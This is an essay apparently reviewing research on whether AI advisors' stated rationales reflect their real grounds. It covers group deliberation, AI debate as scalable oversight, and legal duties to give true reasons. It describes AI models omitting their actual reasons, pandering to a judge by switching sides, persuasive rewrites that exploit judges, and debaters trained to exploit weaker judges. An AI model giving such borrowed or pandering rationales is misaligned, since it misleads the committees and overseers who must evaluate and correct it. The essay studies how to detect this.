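A single reader loses about 1 point of accuracy, but the committee loses 4. A majority vote corrects scattered mistakes, such as one member's misreading of the budget, but it reduces accuracy when most members are likely to make the same mistake. Here, the rationale has raised each member's chance of following wrong advice to 75%.

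Members who have all read the same text may also misjudge the same applications. In the extreme case where all five always react identically, the committee would be right only 67% of the time, the same as a single member. These calculations leave out discussion, which is the main reason to expect a committee to do better than separate readers.

### Whether discussion filters out bad reasons

The influential argumentative theory of reasoning, proposed by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber in 2011, gives grounds for optimism. It holds that human reasoning evolved less for finding the truth on one's own than for arguing with other people. According to the theory, people are biased when they produce arguments, looking mainly for support for what they already believe, but are more demanding when they evaluate arguments from others. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in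 *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, explain why this can work well in a group. Each member builds the best case for her own view, the others look for its weaknesses, and nobody has to examine every side alone. This requires members who disagree but share an interest in the truth.

An advisor can weaken both halves of this process. If everyone starts from the same rationale, members no longer search for arguments separately, so the group has fewer to compare. Members may also examine the advisor's arguments less critically than a colleague's. De Jong and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which people gave in to a smaller majority when it included an AI model. They therefore suggest that members should form their own views first, then use AI to express them better and to rehearse objections before the meeting. They have not tested this, but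 British grant panels could easily try a version of it. Their members already give provisional scores before they meet, so they could receive the advisor's text after scoring.

Even a vigilant group can catch only overstated or invented reasons this way. If a borrowed reason is true and relevant, the members will correctly judge it sound, and they could discuss it at length without discovering that past grants decided the matter.

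Discussion also depends on members mentioning what they know, and psychologists have found since the 1980s that groups are bad at this. Their standard test is the hidden-profile task, in which the group as a whole has enough facts to identify the best option, but each member's share of the facts suggests a worse one. Groups tend to discuss the facts everybody has and neglect those only one person has. Members also prefer to mention facts that support their initial choice.

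Suppose each member of the grants committee has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact that only one member knows, such as an older paper that used the same method, comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all five have read in the advisor's rationale comes up 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83% of the time. The advisor's reasons are therefore more likely to be discussed because everyone received them, whatever their quality.

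### When an AI runs the discussion

If groups fail because members don't share what they know, a good chairperson might help, and researchers have tried giving that job to a language model. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each advantage and minus one for each drawback, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 on the full set of facts. But the facts each member received favoured Myloria, typically by 3 points to 1 or 2.

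Some groups had no facilitator, and others had a one-time message asking them to share information, a human facilitator with no special training, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o knew anything about the cities. Groups with GPT-4o brought up about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups without a facilitator, apparently because it called on quiet members by name. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. The researchers then worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the points for the facts it discussed.

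| Facilitation | Facts discussed favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| One-time message | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 23% |

The four types of facilitation showed no statistically significant differences in either column. The difference between the columns is more striking, because many groups had mentioned enough facts to reach the right answer and still chose another city. Points for or against Myloria, which members had preferred at the start, were much more strongly associated with the final choice than points about Eldoron. Mentioning a fact evidently isn't enough if members have already made up their minds, and a persuasive rationale that everyone reads beforehand could give them all the same starting preference.

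*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the 2026 hiring experiment with 414 people, had a more encouraging result. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. With a language model as facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did so, whether the model addressed the whole group or each member privately. This facilitator did not know the right answer either. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and raised an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early.

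Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two experiments entirely. The city experiment had too few groups to detect a small improvement, but its results make a gain as large as 24 points improbable. The hiring task was probably easier. Its members also started out disagreeing, because the facts they held pointed to three different candidates, and according to the argumentative theory, discussion should work when people disagree. In the city task, members all started with the same wrong favourite. A committee that has just read one persuasive rationale is more like the groups in the city task.

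The measure of success may also have overstated the facilitator's benefit. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously overall. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from members conforming rather than from better judgement. The devil's advocate's contribution also can't be isolated, because the same facilitator provided all three kinds of help.

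Some participants who received private messages disliked that their colleagues got different ones, and wished everyone had received the same messages. The shared facilitator got higher ratings on nearly every question. Sending committee members separate advice may have the same drawback.

An AI devil's advocate could help a grants committee whose members all start out convinced of the same choice by asking whether the method is really new, or what would justify choosing another project. But De Jong and colleagues doubt that AI makes a good opponent during a discussion, because its arguments feel artificial when it has nothing at stake and people may defer to its criticism as readily as to its advice. Its objections, like the members' own, also wouldn't show whether the advisor's stated reason actually led to its recommendation. To test that, the devil's advocate would have to run the advisor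 again on an altered application and tell the committee what changed.

### Faithfulness and deliberation in the same experiment

None of these experiments measured both whether a rationale was faithful and how it affected a group that discussed it. Lane and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's narratives might not describe its reasoning, but studied only screeners' decisions. Marusich and colleagues held the prediction fixed and varied the style of the explanation, without testing which features had produced the prediction. In the facilitation experiments, the model made no recommendation, so there was no rationale whose faithfulness could be tested. The tests of faithfulness compared models' explanations with their behaviour but did not show the explanations to a committee.

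The claim that reasons chosen to persuade mislead committees combines three separate findings: models leave out grounds for their advice, individual readers follow advice more when it comes with reasons, and groups neglect information that only one member holds. These effects plausibly add up, but they might also partly cancel. For example, a committee told the model's actual reason, such as past grants, might get stuck arguing about it and make a worse choice than a committee given a more persuasive reason, such as novelty.

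Mock juries would be a good way to test whether discussion reduces the influence of a false rationale, because volunteers can hear the same case in many separate panels and researchers can record discussions that real courts keep private. The mock trial at the University of North Carolina can't answer this question, since all its jurors were AI systems. In a suitable experiment, every panel would get the same recommendation. Half would also get a rationale that states the main ground for it, as identified by counterfactual tests, and the rest would get an equally long and convincing rationale that states a different ground. Researchers would compare jurors' private votes before and after the discussion to see whether talking reduced the false rationale's influence. They would also ask jurors to predict the advisor's verdict in a similar case, to see whether they had noticed that the rationale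 was false.

### Groups made only of AI agents

Experiments in which AI models advise one another cost much less than experiments with human groups, but they are a poor substitute for them. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one model a question with a known answer and the opinions of five other models, some of which were instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the deciding models withstood one or two misleading opinions, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading. When all five were misleading, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. Accuracy also fell more when the arguments for the wrong answer were longer or came from more capable models.

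The pattern resembles Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. This resemblance does not make the models good stand-ins for jurors, since they were small or older models and read all five opinions at once with no chance to question anyone.

The findings bear more directly on how an advisor reaches its own view, because developers increasingly build systems in which one model consults several others before answering. If the grants advisor changes its recommendation because three other models wrote at length in favour of a project, the number of models and the length of their arguments are among its reasons. A rationale that mentions only the project's merits would omit these reasons, and a committee that tested the advisor by editing the application would not think to look for them.

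## Whether an opposing AI advocate exposes weak or borrowed reasons

In most of the experiments so far, one AI model made its case and nobody answered it. A committee could instead hear from two models, with the second arguing for a different project and attacking the first one's reasons. Researchers call this debate and usually compare it with consultancy, which is closer to what an ordinary advisor does. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer to a judge and has no opponent.

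### Why the truth might have an advantage

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and each model is trained only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the models should learn to tell the truth, because an opponent would expose a lie.

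"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller has to judge only the point where the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places, because each side had a strong incentive to choose its best objection.

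Irving and colleagues also analysed an idealised version of the game, in which the judge can carry out only computations of manageable length. She can settle problems in the class NP by checking a solution that someone gives her. They proved that if she watches a perfectly played debate, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a dishonest one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

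Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched it.

| Judges' accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
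| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were, mainly by best-of-N selection with a scorer that, like the judge, had not read the story. More persuasive debaters led AI judges to more accurate answers, because selection helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. This is the strongest evidence against the worry that selecting for persuasiveness leads judges away from the truth. But when they applied the same selection to consultants, who argue without an opponent, the judges became less accurate. Choosing the most persuasive arguments therefore seems to help a judge only when somebody is there to answer them.

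The result also depends on the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. A grants committee can check quotations from an application, but it has no text against which to check a claim that a method is new to the field.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people have stronger feelings about than the plot of an unfamiliar story. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued about claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, with a single AI advisor. Debate's advantage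 was large for judges with mainstream views, but for the sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

The average change after consultancy is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. When judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% switched to it. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% kept it. An unopposed AI can therefore persuade about half of its listeners to abandon a correct answer. People who are unsure may be even easier to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which AI models argued as persuasively for falsehoods as for truths when listeners had little confidence in their answers. The falsehoods were relatively less persuasive when listeners were already confident of the truth.

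Consultancy is a harsh stand-in for a real advisor, however, because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real advisor picks its own answer and should be right more often than that. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If people reacted the same way to an advisor that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, which is slightly more often than after a debate but less often than if they always followed the advisor.

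Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied almost this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people hard questions, of which GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, and told them the model was usually right. Everyone could question the model, but half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. An opposing advocate may therefore be most useful when the advisor is wrong, and a committee that measures only its average accuracy could miss this benefit.

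Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. They balanced each group of judges so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

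Debate improved the judges' accuracy, but more than half of the gain only brought them up to the 50% they would have got by guessing. Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models' accuracy changed little when they judged without an assigned belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, whereas Khan's judges could not have known the story. Committee members are in between,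 since they have the application but may have had only ten minutes to read it.

### Winning by presentation

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an argument's style could outweigh its substance. They generated a debate about each of four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies or repeatedly returning to the facts that listeners had heard first.

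Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only the rewrites that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so ordinary padding would probably have a smaller effect.

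The experiment is better evidence about judges than about debate. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had the chance to point out that a speech was padded or contained a fallacious step. There is some evidence that pointing this out would have helped, since participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants identified it unaided.

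People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But there were only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap may just mean that two of them were easier than the others.

The debaters in both of these 2026 experiments followed instructions and had no training in how to win. Training could make them more honest or more skilled at exploiting the judge, and there is early evidence for both. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), whose debate training reduced reward hacking. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), whose training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit that judge.

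### Models that argue against their measured beliefs

In all these experiments, researchers decided which answer was true and counted any debater who defended the other one as lying. But a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer isn't lying, and may defend it just as well. In an earlier experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore measured what models believed before asking them to debate (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025).

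The researchers started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction, and has to decide whether to keep working on it. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times. The researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief, then reworded the question and asked again. They discarded every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

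Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model. If a model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured taking the law into one's own hands. All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when the question did not describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they expected no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected one.

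This resembles the pandering that economists predict, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. A debater told to win can choose the easier side without misreporting anything, whereas an advisor's job is to say which project it thinks best. Still, an operator who tells an advisor to "get this committee to agree" gives it much the same instruction the debaters received.

The models then debated one another for three rounds, arguing each side of every question. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The debaters had been told that the judge held particular views, but it was instructed to be objective and played no character. All four models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, both in debates and as consultants. So by switching sides to please the judge, the models often took the position they defended less successfully. The experiment doesn't show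 whether switching would have helped them win with a judge who did hold the views described.

The judge's own opinions may explain part of the result, which Carro and colleagues read as support for the claim that lying convincingly is hard. When a question was repeated with different debaters and arguments, the judge chose the same side 78% to 86% of the time. Some questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, also had an answer that nearly everyone would prefer. If the judge and the debaters shared most of their moral views, a model that argued for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too.

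Another model, GPT-5-chat, then compared single arguments without being told which model had written them or what that model believed. Each pair came from the same model on the same question, with one argument for its measured belief and one against. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the opposing view more. Carro and colleagues suggest that models, like people, may produce more elaborate arguments when defending something they don't believe. Another possibility is that an unpopular position needs more defending. Either way, a committee should not take a clear, well-supported rationale as a sign that the advisor holds the view it is defending.

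The researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak. A model that gives the same answer under every wording has a stable answer, which may or may not be a belief. The measure also shows only which answer a model favours, not why, and a committee would need to know why to detect a borrowed reason.

### A right answer with the wrong reasons

Suppose the grants committee hears a second AI argue for a rival project. The second AI says the method the first advisor praised isn't new. The advisor replies that the earlier work used a different technique, the second AI has no answer, and the committee funds the first project. The debate has tested whether the method is new, and perhaps whether the project deserves the money, but not whether the method's novelty led the advisor to recommend the project. The advisor recommended it because of the past grants, which nothing in the debate required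 anyone to mention.

Debate tests whether an answer survives attack, but a debater can win by defending the right answer with reasons other than the ones that led to it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that a correct verdict does not determine which arguments a debater used to reach it. This made no difference to Khan's judges, who wanted only the right answer about the story. Debate is much less useful to a committee that also wants to know which criteria its advisor applies, so that it can object to them or predict the next recommendation.

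A debate might even encourage borrowed reasons. Three members dislike past grants as a criterion, so an opponent could easily attack an advisor for citing them. An advisor that expects an opponent therefore has more reason to leave them out. If developers trained it on the debates it won, it would learn to cite whatever was hardest to attack. The committee would then get better arguments, which is useful, but could learn less from them about the advisor.

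The opponent could raise the past grants, but whether it does depends on whether that would help its case. If the rival applicant has never held a grant, the accusation might win over the three members who object to the criterion. If both applicants have long lists of past grants, the accusation helps neither side, and the committee could hear an excellent debate in which neither advocate mentions the feature that put both applicants on the shortlist. The opponent might also make the accusation when it is false, because those three members would welcome it just as much.

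### What an opponent could do to test an advisor's grounds

If the advisor denies an accusation about its grounds, the committee cannot tell who is right from the two sides' words alone. Irving and colleagues gave the example of a coin toss, where two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it. In a debate about grounds, the committee needs to see how the advisor behaves when the application changes.

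The opponent could therefore make a prediction instead of an accusation: "If the past grants are deleted, this advisor will reject the proposal." Someone independent of both models would make the edit, run the advisor 50 times and give the committee the count. The count would play the role that marked quotations played for Khan's judges. The prediction would also be easier to judge than the debate about the project, because the committee can check whether the advisor still recommends the proposal without the past grants but has no answer key for whether the proposal deserves funding.

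An opponent would also make this kind of counterfactual test less work for the committee, because it could search privately through the many possible edits and present only the most damaging result, just as Alice mentioned only the passport.

However, the opponent would have to name its test before the runs that count. Suppose the advisor recommends a project in 90% of runs, and the opponent tries 200 edits that make no real difference, with ten runs of each. By chance alone, two or three of those edits will appear to cut the recommendation rate to 60% or less. Fifty new runs of the edit the opponent chose would almost certainly show that the drop was due to chance.

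A penalty could then give the advisor a reason to be accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed, for its own experiments, the original proposal's rule that a judge should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. If a grants committee applied that rule strictly, it would punish the applicant for the advisor's false account of its reasons. It would be fairer to lower the advisor's score in training and let the committee decide about the project separately. The advisor could still escape the penalty by never saying what led to its recommendation. If it says only "Fund this project. Its method is new," it makes no claim that the reruns could disprove, so the opponent would first have to ask directly whether the advisor would have recommended the project without the past grants.

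Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The committee could not read those numbers, so an opponent that found traces of the past grants in them would still need a rerun to prove it. If the advisor has no access to its own grounds, its mistaken account of them is not an intentional lie, and its activations may contain no sign of dishonesty.

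Developers would also have to choose the opponent's reward carefully. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be copies of one model, so that neither could overpower the other. A copy of the grants advisor would probably favour past grants too, and if its goal was to get a rival project funded, it would stay silent about past grants whenever its own candidate had them. An opponent rewarded for predicting the advisor's behaviour better than the advisor's own rationale does would gain from finding the preference for past grants, whichever candidate had them.

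Such an opponent could also test for pandering by changing only the description of the committee. In the 2025 experiment, a description of the judge often changed which side a model chose to defend.

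## A duty to state the real reasons

Testing an advisor's actual reasons is more useful if the committee has already decided how closely the stated reasons must match them. The committee could require the advisor to state the main reasons for its recommendation and forbid it to cite as a reason anything that did not materially influence the recommendation.

In one version of the grants example, the advisor recommends the project in 90% of runs. This falls to 80% if the budget doubles and to 30% without the past grants, while the novelty of the method makes no difference. Only a rationale that cites the past grants meets the duty to state the real reasons.

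| Rationale | Names the principal ground | Avoids reasons that had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Because the method is new" | No | No |
| "Because the budget is modest" | No | Yes |
| "Because she has won grants before and the method is new" | Yes | No |
| "Mainly because she has won grants before" | Yes | Yes |

The rationale that cites both the past grants and the new method includes the factor that mattered most, the past grants. But the method's novelty didn't count, and a member who dislikes the past grants as a criterion may still vote yes because she thinks it did.

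"Principal" and "material" need numerical thresholds before anyone can apply them. An operator might call a ground principal if removing it changes the recommendation rate by at least 30 percentage points, and material if the change is at least 10. Grounds in between would be optional. Chance alone can shift the measured difference by up to about 20 points with 50 runs of each version (with and without the ground), and by about 5 points with 800 runs of each. A norm with a low threshold therefore takes many runs to enforce.

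The norm doesn't require the grounds to be good ones, or even true, so a committee needs a separate rule against fabrication.

### Agencies that must stand on the grounds they gave

American courts hold government agencies to a related rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. Under the plan then under review, their preferred shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved the reorganisation only on condition that the managers gave up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had established for people in positions of trust.

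The Court found that judges had established no such principle for managers who bought shares openly and at a fair price. The Commission then offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that it knew from long experience how dangerous this could be. The Court accepted that the Commission could have based its order on those considerations. Because the Commission had not done so, the Court could not uphold the order on them and sent the case back.

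Part of the Court's reasoning does not apply to an AI advisor. Congress had given the judgement about fairness to the Commission, so a court could not make it on the Commission's behalf. A grants committee does have the power to decide, and it may fund a project for reasons the advisor never considered. In this it is more like an appeal court reviewing a trial court. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that an appeal court may uphold a judgment that rests on the wrong reasons, and that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress did not state. The Court's other argument, that nobody can review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it, applies much better to committees.

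The rule did not stop the Commission from reaching the same result again. It reconsidered the case and gave new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947. Justice Black had predicted something like this in his 1943 dissent. He wrote that the Court could make the Commission use more words, but he doubted that they would make its purpose any clearer.

He was only partly right, because the Commission's second explanation did give the managers an argument they could contest. It described how managers could influence the share price during a reorganisation, for example through their control of accounting and dividend policy. But the rule never required the Commission to show that these considerations were behind its first decision. An operator could satisfy the same rule by recording an advisor's rationale on the day of the advice and never changing it, even if that rationale was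 never the real reason for the advice.

### The reason for a census question

The Supreme Court went further in 2019. The Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the census, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The record in the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* did not match the Secretary's stated reason. He had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why he wanted it, but saw his own job as to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office without success. Commerce staff later suggested the Justice Department's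 Civil Rights Division, which showed interest only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question.

Officials were doing best-of-N selection by hand, trying one rationale after another for a fixed conclusion, and the one they ended up with was plausible. Earlier in the judgment, the Court had found the Secretary's decision reasonable on the evidence before him, but it sent the matter back because the only reason he had given seemed "contrived". Agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine their genuine reasons, and the Court thought that accepting invented ones would make judicial review an empty ritual.

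The ruling is narrower than the accuracy norm. The Court stressed that officials often have unstated reasons, including political ones, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the officials also had others. A grants advisor that cited only the new method would fail that standard, since novelty had no influence. One that cited only the modest budget might pass, although the past grants mattered six times as much.

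Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He feared that political opponents would accuse officials of hidden motives whenever they disliked a policy, and that courts would face endless disputes over documents. The census case gives some support to his worry about the burden, since the evidence included more than 12,000 pages of internal material and the lower court had ordered officials to testify.

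Investigating an AI advisor's real reasons can take much less work, because an operator can delete the past grants from an application and run the advisor again without putting anyone under oath. Thomas's concern applies more directly to questions about what the operator wanted, because answering them means searching emails and instructions, as it did at the Commerce Department.

### What lenders must tell people they turn down

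A rule for lenders comes closest to the full norm. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

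The rule applies even when the true reason looks strange. A lender that marked down an applicant for the age of her car has to tell her so, whether or not she sees the connection to repaying a loan. She then has something to dispute, and a lender embarrassed by the reason may stop using it.

For scoring systems, the commentary also describes two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who just passed or of all applicants. These invented scores show that the two methods can give different reasons.

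| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 28 | 27 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt (13) when compared with people who barely passed, but on income (18) when compared with everyone. A lender that gave two reasons would name both, but one that gave a single reason could choose which to name by choosing its method. Counterfactual tests of language models have a similar weakness, because their results depend on what replaces the feature being tested. An operator should choose the comparison before seeing which answer the committee would prefer.

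The commentary has a useful provision for decisions made in stages. If an applicant fails an automatic score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes it but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area that leads to a personal review, they must come from both. A research funder that used an AI tool to eliminate weak proposals before a panel met could follow the same principle by giving eliminated applicants the tool's grounds rather than a paragraph written by staff afterwards.

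An explanation can be accurate under Regulation B without being helpful. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it need not explain why the factor counts. The rule also covers only refusals and other unfavourable decisions, so a lender need not tell a successful borrower why she succeeded. The rationale that misled the grants committee, however, was an argument for saying yes.

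The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave lenders guidance on applying these duties to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A later circular, 2023-03, warned that vague or overly broad reasons break the law, according to a copy posted by Compliance Alliance. Under that reading, a lender could not hide a specific objection behind a general phrase, as the grants advisor does when it writes "a strong track record" instead of "past grants". The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

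The regulation is still in force, though the CFPB amended it in April 2026, effective 21 July. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the notices of reasons, but one makes them more important. It removes the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results alone. An applicant who suspects discrimination now has less use for statistics about outcomes, and may depend more on the reasons the lender gives her.

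### How candid a judge has to be

Courts hold agencies to the reasons they give, but scholars disagree about how open judges must be about their own reasons. Schwartzman says the idea that a judge should not mislead people about why she decided a case is surprisingly controversial. He defends a duty of sincerity but not a general duty of candour. In his view, a judge must believe the legal justification she publishes but need not disclose everything else that influenced her.

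*A Theory of Judicial Candor* also holds that judges must, at a minimum, believe their arguments and conclusions, avoid misleading readers, and take care to make their reasoning understandable. It describes fuller disclosure as an ideal that is admirable but not always required.

Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, argues for candour and warns against makeweights, which are arguments that a judge adds to make a decision look better supported. A makeweight can cause trouble in later cases, because lawyers and lower courts may treat it as a reason that could decide them. The grants advisor adds a makeweight when it cites the past grants and then adds the new method as a further reason.

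The case for less candour rests mainly on the problems candour can cause. *Insincere Rules*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, mentions the argument that judges who disclose less can stay on better terms with their colleagues. The essay adds that judges rely on other officials to enforce their decisions and cannot review everything lower courts do, which gives them an incentive to announce rules they do not believe are right. For example, a court that thought the police could reasonably detain someone for 48 hours might announce a 24-hour limit because it expected the police to exceed it.

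An AI advisor that expected the committee to discount whatever it said might have a similar motive to overstate a project's novelty. But the judge in the example has the authority to set the limit, whereas the committee, not the advisor, has authority over the grant. An advisor that shades its reasons to steer the vote takes some of that authority away. The argument about colleagues carries over even less well, because judges on a panel may have to compromise on an opinion that a majority will sign, and nobody has to sign the advisor's rationale. An advisor therefore has less excuse than a judge for leaving out its main reason.

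The accuracy norm is also stricter than sincerity because an advisor can break it by honestly reporting the wrong reason. A judge who honestly believes that precedent decided a case is being sincere, even if the defendant's manner influenced the decision more. Sincerity may be the most that the law can require of judges, since nobody can rerun a judge the way an operator can rerun an AI model.

### Rules for AI reasons and records

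The right to explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026). The Act will also require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. However, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, someone could receive an explanation from an organisation that the Act does not yet oblige to keep the records that would help them check it.

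Logs will help only if they contain enough information to rerun the advisor. One of the model essays that ComplexDiscovery published with its article lists ordinary engineering choices that limit a log, such as storing one request in a hundred, keeping a coded fingerprint of the prompt instead of its text, or recording that a service answered without noting which version of the model it used. Each may be a sensible way to control costs, but any of them could make it impossible to rerun last year's advisor on last year's application with the past grants removed. Even a complete log of what the system did would not show which feature of the application influenced it.

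Lawyers in the United States have been debating a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 on machine-generated evidence. ComplexDiscovery described it as still unsettled at the end of August 2026, with the advisory committee due to return to it in the autumn. Rules of evidence govern what parties may put before a court, so they do not cover advice to a grants committee or a draft that an AI tool writes for a judge's own staff.

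AI developers have their own honesty rules, including those in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. But any rule addressed to a model gives committees only limited protection. The model may not follow it, just as the Old Bailey prosecutors invented evidence despite their instructions. The rule also does not bind the operator, who can still mislead the committee by choosing among honest drafts.

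### If the advisor does not know its own grounds

A duty to report the real reasons looks unfair, or pointless, if the advisor cannot tell what they are. The experiments on introspection suggest that models have at best partial knowledge of their own reasons. Punishing a model for inaccurate reports might only teach it to make guesses that are less likely to be punished.

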